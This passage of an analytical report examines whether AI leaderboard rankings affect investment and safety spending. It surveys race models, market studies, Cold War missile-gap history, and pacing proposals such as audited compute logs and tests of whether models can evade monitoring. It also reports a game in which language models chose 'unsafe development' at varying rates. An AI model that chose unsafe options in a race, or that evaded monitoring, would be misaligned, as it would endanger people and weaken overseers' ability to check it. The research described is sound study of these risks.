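The fall in Zhipu's shares comes closest to showing an effect of rank in these data. Until Kimi K3 appeared, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest Artificial Analysis score of any open-weight model. MiniMax had a different advantage, as its M3 was the only open model that could take both images and video as input. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open models, but they have large businesses besides AI, and their shares moved much less. But Kimi K3 was also a better model, so Zhipu could have expected to lose customers to it even without a published ranking.

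DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27. Investors may have waited until they knew that others had noticed, which would fit Morris and Shin's model. Or they may have learned something new, because figures on R1's popularity and outside analyses came out during that week.

A lower share price matters to an AI company when it needs to raise money or pays its staff in shares. After a 35% fall, Zhipu would have to issue about 54% more shares to raise the same amount, while Alphabet could continue to pay for its research from profits. Moonshot was reportedly planning to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual revenue. If investors moved money from Zhipu to Moonshot, the gap between Chinese companies would widen, but Moonshot, the strongest Chinese challenger, would have more to spend on catching up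 with the American companies.

Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it, and total demand for chips grew, contrary to the fear behind Nvidia's stock losses. The company's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

### Bond yields around model releases

Two releases are too few to separate investors' reactions from the effects of other news. With many releases, unrelated events should partly cancel out. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose these companies for being most consistently near the top of the Arena leaderboard.

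One study examined US government bonds instead of shares. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer receives by holding it until the government repays it, and it reflects expectations about the whole economy. Yields should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or think it might kill everyone, because either belief gives them less reason to save.

Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. Yields on long-term bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Using the 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after correcting for testing many bonds at once, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, it would occur 13% of the time.

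Using random dates assumes that one company's release doesn't prompt another's, which is doubtful if companies respond to their rivals. A second test avoids this assumption by keeping the pattern of release dates and shifting the bond data in time. It gave probabilities of 8% and 15%, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

The falls came mainly around the 17 dates when Metaculus users moved their median forecast for the arrival of general AI earlier. Around the 13 dates when they moved it later, the changes were smaller and not statistically significant. Investors therefore seem to react to news that AI is advancing faster, but it is unclear what they conclude from it. They may expect living standards to grow more slowly, or think that both disaster and extreme abundance have become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which the economy grows faster but the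 gains go mostly to wealthy people, who save more and buy safe bonds.

Björkegren extended an earlier version of this study to 47 releases, adding many open-weight models. In the 15 trading days before and after a release, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points if the model was closed and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points if it was open. With the two groups combined, the effect was close to zero. This helps resolve a puzzle in the earlier results, which implied that a few AI releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by an implausible 1.5 percentage points.

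One possible reason for the difference is that any company can download and adapt an open model, so its release may lead many firms to borrow and invest. Björkegren doesn't claim to have shown this. The rises after open releases are less certain than the falls after closed ones, and in some tests they are hard to distinguish from the general trend.

Björkegren also split the releases by Arena score and by distance from the best model at the time, and found no clear difference in how yields moved. This test can't establish that investors don't care who leads. The scores came from a single copy of the leaderboard made in August 2025, so investors in 2023 had not seen them. They are a better measure of a model's quality than of its published rank. Even a large shift of money from one AI company to another might leave government bonds unchanged, since bonds depend on the economy as a whole.

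There was also no clear difference between releases where Metaculus forecasts moved earlier and those where they moved later, although Andrews and Farboodi did find one in their more recent sample. The two studies cover different models, and results from small groups of releases can easily differ.

Lower yields make borrowing cheaper, which could speed up AI development, but probably not by much. If the five largest technology firms had borrowed all of the $380 billion they invested in 2025, a rate 0.1 percentage points lower would have saved them $380 million a year, a thousandth of what they invested.

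### Share prices around 65 releases

Share prices should show more clearly which companies investors expect to gain. Borri and colleagues used OpenRouter's records of tokens, spending and users to measure how fast AI use was growing each week. They then ranked companies of all kinds by how closely their share prices followed that growth, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth after new models came out.

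After 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was weakly significant. The reaction to 36 releases by other developers was smaller.

So investors seem to respond more to news from the leading developers. But Borri and colleagues classified releases by developer, not by the model's rank. A release from OpenAI may move prices because its models are better, or because more people pay attention to OpenAI. Most of the exposed companies also weren't AI developers. They included AppLovin, which sells advertising software, and Western Digital, which makes data storage. The study is evidence about who investors think will profit from AI in general, but it can't show whether news of a lead brings the leader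 more money.

### What would show an effect of rank

None of these studies separates a model's rank from its quality or its price. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, explains that self-fulfilling beliefs are hard to demonstrate because the belief must be false or arbitrary at the start and must cause the outcome that later confirms it. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must fail to understand their own part in the process. A bandwagon effect doesn't require this misunderstanding, because investors may follow a leader while knowing why its lead is growing.

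A good test would use changes in rank unrelated to quality. Near-ties are one source, as they were in the French elections. When two models have almost the same Arena score, the order can be mostly luck. If the narrow winner then attracts clearly more customers or investment than the runner-up, rank itself is probably the reason. This is harder to test in AI, where only a few companies ever compete for first place, than in France, which has thousands of local contests to compare.

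Revisions to an index are another source of evidence. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September and October 2026, companies' scores moved even though their models stayed the same. A researcher could check whether the shares of listed companies such as Alphabet, Zhipu and MiniMax moved as well. The result would need careful interpretation, because harder tests also give investors better information about quality.

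The limited evidence from customers' choices doesn't point to a simple bandwagon. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 62% a year later, but only 23% in July 2026. American models still held the top places on the main rankings, yet most of the growth went to other developers. Use of the four companies' models on OpenRouter still grew almost fortyfold over the eighteen months.

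Price is the most likely reason for the shift. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. The marketplace handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and many of its customers are software developers who can test models themselves. People who can't have more reason to rely on a ranking, as voters who knew little about politics seemed to rely on polls.

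Evidence from fundraising is weaker still. Moonshot's plan to sell shares became public within days of Kimi K3's release, but companies prepare such sales for months, and investors could judge the model directly rather than rely on its rank. To find an effect of rank, a researcher would need to compare companies with similar models and revenues but different leaderboard positions. Private companies raise money too rarely for many such comparisons.

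### Betting on the top model

The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket offer contracts on the "best AI model" that depend only on rank. They pay out based on which model is first on Arena's text leaderboard, according to DeFi Rate. Kalshi's customers bet on a particular model, while Polymarket's bet on the company behind it.

First place can depend on arbitrary contract rules. Polymarket's November 2025 contract used the ranking without "style control" (an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers), according to Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November*. If Google and xAI had tied, Google would have won because it comes first alphabetically. A similar contract a month later used the ranking with style control, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model at the end of December*. The same votes can therefore produce different winners, which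 gives researchers another way to separate rank from quality.

The prices of these contracts show who people expect to lead, but not whether that expectation helps the company. In August 2026, Kalshi had a contract on which company would end the year first in coding on LiveBench, a leaderboard with regularly rewritten questions. Anthropic was ahead by two points. Traders were paying almost 60 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar if Anthropic won, implying a chance of nearly 60%. A panel of eight experts put Anthropic's chance at 35%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Seven of the eight pointed out that OpenAI had not yet released a specialized coding model in its latest series.

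Traders may have put too much trust in the current ranking, or the experts may have expected too much from a model that did not exist yet. One contract isn't enough to tell which, but many such contracts could show whether traders regularly overrate the current leader. If they do, anyone who treats the prices as forecasts will overrate the leader too.

These markets could also help measure the effect of rank, because investors should react only to changes they didn't expect. In June 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic an 87% chance of having the top model at the end of the month, according to Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year*, so investors had little reason to react unless another company came first. A researcher could collect such surprise wins and check whether the winners' valuations rose afterwards.

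Anthropic has no listed shares whose price could react to such news, but Polymarket also has a contract on how much the company will be worth when it first sells shares to the public. In November 2026, traders on *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* put the chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion at about 66%. They had traded only about $319,000, so a few bets could move the price as much as a change in the company's rank would.

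## What knowledge of the gap does to safety spending

A company that attracts investors because it leads can spend their money on speed or on safety. Patent-race models leave out this choice, because effort in them only brings the prize closer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) includes it in a model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but if the winner has taken too few, its AI causes a disaster that harms everyone. The paper compares what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. An accurate leaderboard would move teams from the second case to the third.

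### A narrow lead and a wide lead

In the version with two teams, each has a fixed capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so a team competes with

k = x − s.

The team with the higher k wins, and its s is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it. Enmity, η (eta), is how much a team minds losing to its rival, and when η is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

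Suppose both teams know both capabilities, η is 0.5, and the leader is 0.1 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the follower 0.1, which makes their performance equal, and the leader wins ties. The follower could win by cutting its safety slightly, but its chance of avoiding disaster would then be below 10%, so winning would be worth less than 0.1. Letting the leader win gives the follower a 20% chance of getting 0.5, which is worth 0.1, so it gains nothing from the cut. If the leader chose more safety, the follower would overtake it, so the risk of disaster stays at 80%.

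With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose full safety. The follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.4 to win. It prefers the certain 0.5 it gets if the leader wins safely, so the risk falls to zero.

In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1:

| Gap | Risk of disaster if η = 0.5 | Risk of disaster if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
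| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A published lead estimate can therefore make the teams more or less careful, depending on what they believed before. With η at 0.5, if both teams thought the gap was 0.5 and then learned that it was 0.1, the leader would cut its safety from 1 to 0.2.

### When luck can decide the winner

The better performer always wins in this model, as if research involved no luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the same payoffs but made winning a matter of probability. They wrote about states developing a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or powerful AI. State i beats state j with probability

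e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

Elo ratings use the same kind of curve. The number m is how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows, the result approaches the original model, in which any advantage is enough to win.

The equations usually have no simple solution, but they do for two equally capable states. Each chooses a safety of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.5, this gives:

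| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with 0.1 more performance | Safety of equal rivals | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 40 | 98% | 0.10 | 90% |

When luck matters a lot, cutting safety buys too little extra chance of winning to be worth the danger.

A gap makes both sides more careful here too. If m is 10 and one state is 0.5 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.91 and the follower 0.57. The risk of disaster is about 15%, compared with 60% for equal rivals. Publishing capabilities can therefore lead states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, or to cut safety in order to win if they discover they are close.

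The danger of secrecy partly determines which effect is larger on average. A state that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is, because it expects to be ahead. Under secrecy, the danger therefore comes from contests between two weak sides, where even the winner has taken few precautions, while with public capabilities it comes from contests between sides of similar capability.

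Suppose decisiveness is unlimited, η is 0.5, and each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a given range. The formulas then give these average risks of disaster:

| Range of capabilities | States know no capabilities | States know only their own | States know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In the wider range, both states are weak enough to cut safety in only 14% of contests when capabilities are secret, but close enough to cut it in 23% when capabilities are public. Publishing capabilities more than doubles the risk in this range. In the narrow range, publishing them lowers the risk slightly, even though decisiveness is at its maximum.

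Public information becomes safer than private information as decisiveness (m) falls. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, it is riskier only when m is above about 6. This is because states that know they are level increase their safety sharply when luck matters more. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability expects a wider gap, so a little more luck hardly changes its chances and it keeps its safety about the same.

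Nobody has measured decisiveness in AI. Many customers use several AI providers, so a company with a slightly better model doesn't take the whole market. That suggests decisiveness is low, in which case publishing the gap should make companies more careful on average. But some people expect the first company to automate AI research to pull permanently ahead. Companies that believe this would value even a small lead highly, and a leaderboard showing a near-tie could then lead them to spend less on safety. The effect depends on how decisive companies believe a lead would be, even if they are wrong.

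The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but an AI company in second or third place can train a dangerous model too. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each side benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. With η at 0.5, equal rivals choose a quarter less safety, or 0.3 instead of 0.4 when m is 10.

### Followers who gamble

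A large gap is reassuring in these models partly because each side chooses its level of safety only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands the technology better, and it can choose a weaker but safer version.

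If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is very far behind, the follower doesn't deploy a risky version. In that case the danger increases if the follower catches up, as in the simpler models. But a very hostile follower that is only somewhat behind will deploy a version it doesn't fully understand, because it has no other way to win. The leader may respond by taking more risks. If this follower catches up, the danger falls, because the follower no longer needs to take that risk.

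Stafford and colleagues give the example of an American weapons programme, where Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to finish first but Russia might. A published lead of six months could likewise affect a friendly government and a hostile one differently. Among hostile rivals, news of a medium-sized gap may be the most dangerous, because the follower can still win, but only by sacrificing safety.

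### Restraint that depends on seeing the rival

Rivals may also be able to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means advancing AI slowly enough for safety research to keep up. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 patent-race model, and Koh ask whether companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

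In one model, two companies choose how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose two equal companies' profits would grow 10% a year if both raced and 5% if both kept to the speed of safety research. If the disaster risk from racing is constant, both companies are worse off racing when that risk is above 5% a year.

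Each company might still want to race while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and that restraint can last when the risk is high. When the risk is moderate, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

When restraint holds, a company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits at a chosen distance ahead of safety research. If the estimated lead shrinks, it could therefore mean that restraint is working, although commentators would probably report it as a tighter race.

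Hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain. Suppose that safety research slows two rival companies to half speed. If one secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month of progress on the other for every month before the other notices. Six weeks of secrecy, as with Mythos Preview, would gain it three weeks of progress, and a year would gain it six months. The longer companies keep new models internal, the more a company can gain by cheating and the less reason its rival has to trust it.

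In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that can stop development but never restart it. When the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop. If they find out too slowly, a company that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival followed, so it is possible that neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

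Faster news about a rival can also make a company less willing to stop. If the company suspects that its rival would never stop, and can quickly learn what the rival has done, it may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. At middling levels of trust, somewhat better monitoring can therefore remove the incentive to stop early, and that incentive returns only when monitoring improves further.

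Companies in these models mainly need to know whether a rival is still advancing, which an estimate of its lead doesn't show. A leaderboard would also be slow to show that a rival had secretly returned to full speed, because it covers only released models.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a more radical form of openness, in which companies immediately publish the research findings that improve their models. No company could then get ahead by speeding up, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. In theory, companies would slow to the pace they would choose as a group. A leaderboard can't have this effect, because followers learn from it that someone has a better model but not how to build one.

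Gan estimates the stakes using a scenario in which three companies go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, both assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. If they kept racing but each had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would still be 54%. These figures are not predictions, but they illustrate how a large increase in safety spending could reduce the risk much less than a slower pace would.

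Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for every company, because its rivals slow down only partially.

### A race game with people and language models

Formal models assume that competitors calculate their best choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested about 340 people in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

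A winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything. If all of the winner's choices had been unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was lower if some had been safe.

Even the smallest lead won the whole prize, so cutting safety once was very tempting. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safe development get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the prize with only a 10% chance of losing it, for an average of about 99 points.

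The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, and found no difference between 60% and 90%. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The rival's last move mattered most. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just made one.

Position mattered too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, it disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

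Every player could see the standings, so the experiment doesn't show what publishing them does. A researcher could test this by hiding the standings from half of the pairs. Hiding the rival's moves separately from the standings would also be useful, because players respond strongly to a rival's unsafe choices, and a leaderboard shows companies who is ahead but seldom how much testing their rivals skipped.

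In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose it more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%), and the description changed these rates more than the model's position did.

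It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. More capable models may do better, but the results are still a poor guide to how AI companies or their executives would behave.

### Clauses about rivals in safety policies

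AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. In the versions in force in 2025, some of these commitments depended on competitors. OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards in similar circumstances, and Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

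These clauses referred to rivals' precautions, not to who was ahead. Under the OpenAI clause, only a careless rival could justify weaker safeguards, however close or far behind it was. People in the race game likewise responded more to a rival's unsafe choices than to the standings. Information about rivals' safety work could therefore affect a company's precautions more directly than a leaderboard does.

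Another kind of threshold depends on a company's own speed, so a change in the company's lead would not by itself affect the threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold of this kind, which was for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models.

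### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the clearest recent case of a company shifting resources toward safety, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to work such as alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones.

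*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement, which called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but at most a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. These estimates helped to show how much of a lead the delay could use up, but the reason Amodei gave for the delay was a higher standard of security and alignment.

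The measured gap between American and Chinese models widened that autumn, so the timing would also fit the theory that a leader takes more care when its lead grows. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and Amodei described them as close behind. One delay can't show whether the gap with China influenced the decision.

### Publishing the pace instead of the gap

A week before Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for companies to slow down together. They would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures.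 He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures. Three OpenAI models had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their scores differed largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit barring models with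 a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 149.

Companies under a pre-training loss limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also use the time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could manipulate the measure. For example, a very capable model that did without the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly. They would still support a loss limit as one part of a larger agreement.

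Each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of loss curves but not their heights. They can see whether a company is speeding up without learning exactly who is ahead. If near-ties lead companies to cut safety spending, loss curves are less dangerous to publish than leaderboards.

Kaplan would use three other measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The capability score could be the same kind of number that leaderboards publish, but companies would use it to see when to wait instead of whom they have to beat.

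### What outsiders can check

Companies can agree to pace themselves only if they can check on each other, and they have commercial reasons to keep the relevant evidence secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It explains that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but competitors could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

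Data on how companies use their computers might reveal less about their methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every use of their chips and let auditors check the logs. In their example, a company uses 66% of its computing power to develop more capable models if it isn't holding back, and 20% if it is. They argue that companies under strong pressure to cheat could get around basic checks, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

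Figures like these would also help show whether lead estimates affect safety spending. No AI company is known to have raised or cut its safety budget because of a published gap. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees comes closest, but the company gave a different reason. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and other products during its code red, but it is not known to have postponed safety work. Companies don't regularly publish safety budgets, so a cut after a rival's release could easily go unnoticed. If several companies reported each month how much staff and computing power they devote to safety, a researcher could check whether the figures changed after a new ranking.

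## Past estimates of a rival's technological lead and what governments did

Historians can check some past estimates of a rival's technological lead and trace their effect on budgets. It may be years before anyone can do the same for today's estimates of who leads in AI. From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. In the 1980s, people in the United States and Europe feared losing the lead in AI to Japan. During the Second World War, Allied scientists feared that Germany would build the first atomic bomb. All three fears turned out to be wrong, and governments spent heavily in response to each.

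### From 500 Soviet missiles to four

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American analysts monitored the test flights, so they knew roughly what the missile could do, but they had little evidence of how many the Soviets were building. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a note drafted in February 1961 by Sherman Kent, who headed the agency's estimates office. Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the missile was too serious a threat for analysts to stay silent.

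The numbers they gave for mid-1961 changed enormously:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| Later in 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| October 1963, in hindsight | 4 |

*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the separate figures for each agency. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, the military services knew these projections would affect their shares of the defense budget, and the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat made the worst exaggerations.

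A *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960 acknowledged that analysts could not positively identify a single operational Soviet launch site. But they had photographs of only a small part of the country, and reasoned that there could still be missiles they hadn't found. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their estimates were more accurate.

Satellites settled the question. In August 1960, the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. By the summer of 1961, the pictures showed that many suspected missile bases were something else or were barely under construction. A September 6 memorandum, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, called the June figure probably too high. About two weeks later, a new *National Intelligence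 Estimate* (1961) cut it to between 10 and 25 launchers. It explained that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50, far below the 200 it had projected the year before.

Even the new estimate was too high. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of October 1963 reported that the Soviets had deployed the first model at only one base, with four launchers.

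### Secret estimates in an election campaign

All these estimates were secret. According to the CIA's history, intelligence agencies neither published them nor compared them with American plans, but both critics and defenders of President Eisenhower's administration used them in public to make such comparisons. Bird and Bird describe selective leaks, including some to opposition politicians. The Gaither Report, a secret report to Eisenhower on American defenses, was also discussed publicly shortly after it was completed in November 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting about missiles he didn't have.

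John F. Kennedy said that the United States was "losing the satellite missile race", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, and made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. That year, 47% of Americans believed that the Soviets were ahead in making missiles and rockets, according to an article reproduced by the History News Network. Kennedy was officially briefed on the subject during the campaign. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day suggests comparing his speeches from before and after the briefing to see whether he toned down the claim.

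After Sputnik, Eisenhower's administration started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. In March 1961, Kennedy used his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* to ask for $650 million in extra spending, 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of the planned 19, and twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. He told Congress that the United States had not led the world in missile strength, but Bird and Bird conclude that it was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

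Proposed changes listed in a document published by the Office of the Historian would have added $2.0 billion in new spending authority to Eisenhower's $41.8 billion defense budget for fiscal 1962, an increase of about 5%. The publisher's summary of Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) gives an increase of more than 15%, but that figure includes a second request that Kennedy made in July, during a crisis over Berlin. The missile gap was not the main reason for the July request.

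Some of the money in Kennedy's March request was meant to make accidents and rash decisions less likely. He asked for $16 million for protected command posts and communications, compared with $1.34 billion to expand Polaris. He also presented Polaris as a way to reduce danger, because a country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to fire them in a hurry.

### Why the build-up continued

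In the autumn of 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara prepared a force plan for Kennedy. The table in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* shows the American force growing from 122 missiles, 42 on land and 80 in submarines, to 1,887, including 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles. McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) gives the same Minuteman and Polaris numbers for the force the country had built by then. The discovery that the Soviets had almost no ICBMs had not reduced either number.

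The *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, written in 1961, says that most of Kennedy's advisers thought the planned forces were larger than military needs could justify, particularly after the new intelligence. It also warns that a smaller programme might require a "major effort" to win over a public that had come to expect ever more missiles.

Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had worked through the numbers and thought they were "at least twice too high" and that 500 or 600 Minutemen would be enough. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he gave two political reasons for the larger force: what Kennedy and other Democrats had said during the campaign, and pressure from the Air Force, which wanted far more. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 because Congress would find it large enough,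 not because he could show it was necessary. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) quotes the passage.

McNamara gave a different explanation in an interview published by the National Security Archive. New missiles took about seven years to design, buy and deploy, so he planned for what the Soviets could build in that time, and they built less. His private remarks to Kennedy in December 1962 support this account. He said that estimates of the necessary force were so uncertain that the country should buy twice what any reasonable person would recommend, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

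Both explanations are probably partly true. If Kaysen's figure was right, the United States bought 400 to 500 more Minutemen than it needed. The public belief in a gap accounts for roughly that many at most, because McNamara's caution and the Air Force's lobbying would have had some effect without it. The correction may also have helped McNamara resist larger requests. The Air Force wanted 600 more Minutemen in the 1963 budget, and McNamara proposed 100. The head of the bomber and missile command had asked for 10,000 in all.

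The supposed lead still affected politics years after the evidence for it was gone. In October 1963, Kaysen stopped pressing for a smaller force, partly to avoid "presenting a target to Goldwaterism", according to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator who favored a stronger military, ran against Lyndon Johnson in the 1964 presidential election.

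### How the Soviet Union replied

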